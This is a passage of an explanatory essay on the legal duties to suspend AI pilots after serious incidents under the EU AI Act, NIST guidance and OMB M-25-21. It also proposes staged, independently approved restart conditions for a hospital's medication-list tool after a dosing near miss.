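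Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market, so it would not apply to a hospital trying out a finished product. The text of *Article 60* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the developer to submit a test plan to the national authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. A test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's outputs.

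If a serious incident occurs during such a test, the developer must act immediately to reduce the danger. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it has done so, or end it, and it must tell the authority about any suspension. Article 76, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also allows the authority to suspend or end a test. Much like a clinical trial, the test has an outside body that approves the plan and can stop the work. But the developer's duty to stop begins only with a serious incident, so it doesn't cover a near miss.

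The Omnibus also allows EU countries to permit real-world tests of AI in products such as cars and machinery. These countries must apply most of Article 60's conditions, including the duty to suspend, but not the requirement that the AI's outputs be reversible, presumably because actions such as a car's movements in traffic can't be undone.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A provider that rushes out a fix before telling them could therefore break the law, whereas switching the system off preserves the evidence.

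Deployers must report serious incidents to the provider "immediately", which the Commission interprets in its draft guidance as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In some sectors with their own reporting rules, such as medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights.

It is unclear how far Articles 60 and 73 bind anyone today. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026, unchanged. Both articles fall under that date, but they apply to "high-risk" systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until 2027 and 2028. A cautious developer would follow both articles now.

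The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organizations assign responsibility for switching off a system that doesn't perform as intended. When severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, it recommends that they safely stop developing and using the system until they can manage the risk. The second recommendation could cover a serious near miss, but the framework is voluntary and lets each organization decide how much risk to accept.

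Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to stop using any "high-impact" AI system that doesn't comply with its minimum practices, such as testing before use, continuing monitoring and human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt the practices. The memorandum exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The exemption makes it easier to learn from small trials, but it also removes the duty to stop when an agency has the least experience with a system. The memorandum doesn't bind county school districts or private hospitals.

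The state laws concern much larger events than a wrong dose. Before New York adopted California's definition, an earlier version of its law tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

Most organizations running a pilot have no legal duty to stop after a near miss unless a contract or a law specific to their field creates one. An authority that receives a report may order a suspension, but that takes time. Meanwhile, a hospital that has reported a dangerous dose still has to decide what to do with the next patient's list.

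### Restart conditions

The rules also contain little guidance on restarting, so an organization has to write its own conditions. It should write them while the system is off and before anyone has proposed a restart date.

A near miss that luck prevented from doing harm usually involves both an error and a failed check, so the investigator should first find the cause of each. The hospital needs to know why the tool wrote "daily" and why the doctor signed the list. With a good explanation, the investigator can reproduce the error on demand. If the tool copied the frequency from the medicine above methotrexate, reordering the list should remove the error. Waymo found a fault in its cars, but probably not the only one.

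With language models, even the vendor may be unable to find the cause. The hospital could still restart with a restriction that works regardless of the cause, such as having a pharmacist read every high-risk list. It should not restart just because the vendor says the problem is "probably fixed".

The fix then has to pass a test on the original failure and its variants. How strict a restart condition such as "correct doses in 500 old cases" is depends on which cases the hospital picks. An unfixed tool that makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 ordinary cases has a 61% chance of making none in a test of 500 such cases. If the 500 cases all involve medicines that patients take weekly, and the tool gets one in 20 of those wrong, it will almost certainly fail.

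Useful variants for the hospital would include:

- other medicines that patients take once a week
- the same instruction in different words, such as "every Monday" or "7-day interval"
- patients who take one medicine weekly and several others daily
- medicines that patients really should take daily, in case the fix makes the tool write "weekly" too often

The vendor should not see the cases beforehand, and the hospital should use new ones after each failed attempt. The hospital should also test the human check by planting wrong doses in practice lists. If doctors catch 97 of 100, their true miss rate could still be nearly 8%. Doctors who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, so the hospital should mix the practice lists into ordinary work and have someone remove them before they reach a patient.

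An independent decision-maker should then judge the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. Some people correct individual outputs as they appear, others monitor the system's overall performance and redesign it, and a third group enforces laws and contracts. In the hospital, these might be the doctor, the project team and the safety officer. The doctor and the project team should provide evidence, but both had a part in what went wrong, so the safety officer is the better person to approve a restart.

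Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The safety officer therefore needs the authority to refuse a restart, access to the logs and the original standard, and a job that doesn't depend on the pilot's success. If the officer hasn't decided by the planned restart date, the tool should stay off. A small organization without a safety officer could ask one at another hospital to decide. This will take longer, and an outsider may know less about the wards, but it is better than letting the project leader approve their own fix.

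Finally, the system should return in stages, because a test can't reproduce everything that happens on a busy ward. For the hospital, these might be:

1. For two weeks, doctors write every list themselves while the tool drafts its own versions in the background. A pharmacist compares the two.
2. One ward uses the tool for 1,000 lists, and a pharmacist reads every list with a high-risk drug before the patient leaves.
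3. Both wards use it for another 2,000 lists with the same check.
4. The pharmacist goes back to sampling, but reads one list in five instead of one in 20.

If no doctor signs a potentially fatal dose in those 3,000 lists, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of such signings at one in 1,000. If the tool were no better than before, doctors who miss half of the dangerous lists would still have about a 22% chance of signing none of them. The hospital therefore needs the planted errors as well as the clean record.

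The first three stages would take about ten weeks, which is longer than the original pilot had left. The hospital should extend the pilot or decide about wider use with less evidence, but it shouldn't shorten the stages to meet the old end date. If a doctor signs a potentially fatal dose at any stage, the safety officer should switch the tool off that day. After a vendor update, the hospital should repeat the test cases and return to the second stage, unless it can show that the update doesn't affect how the tool writes doses.
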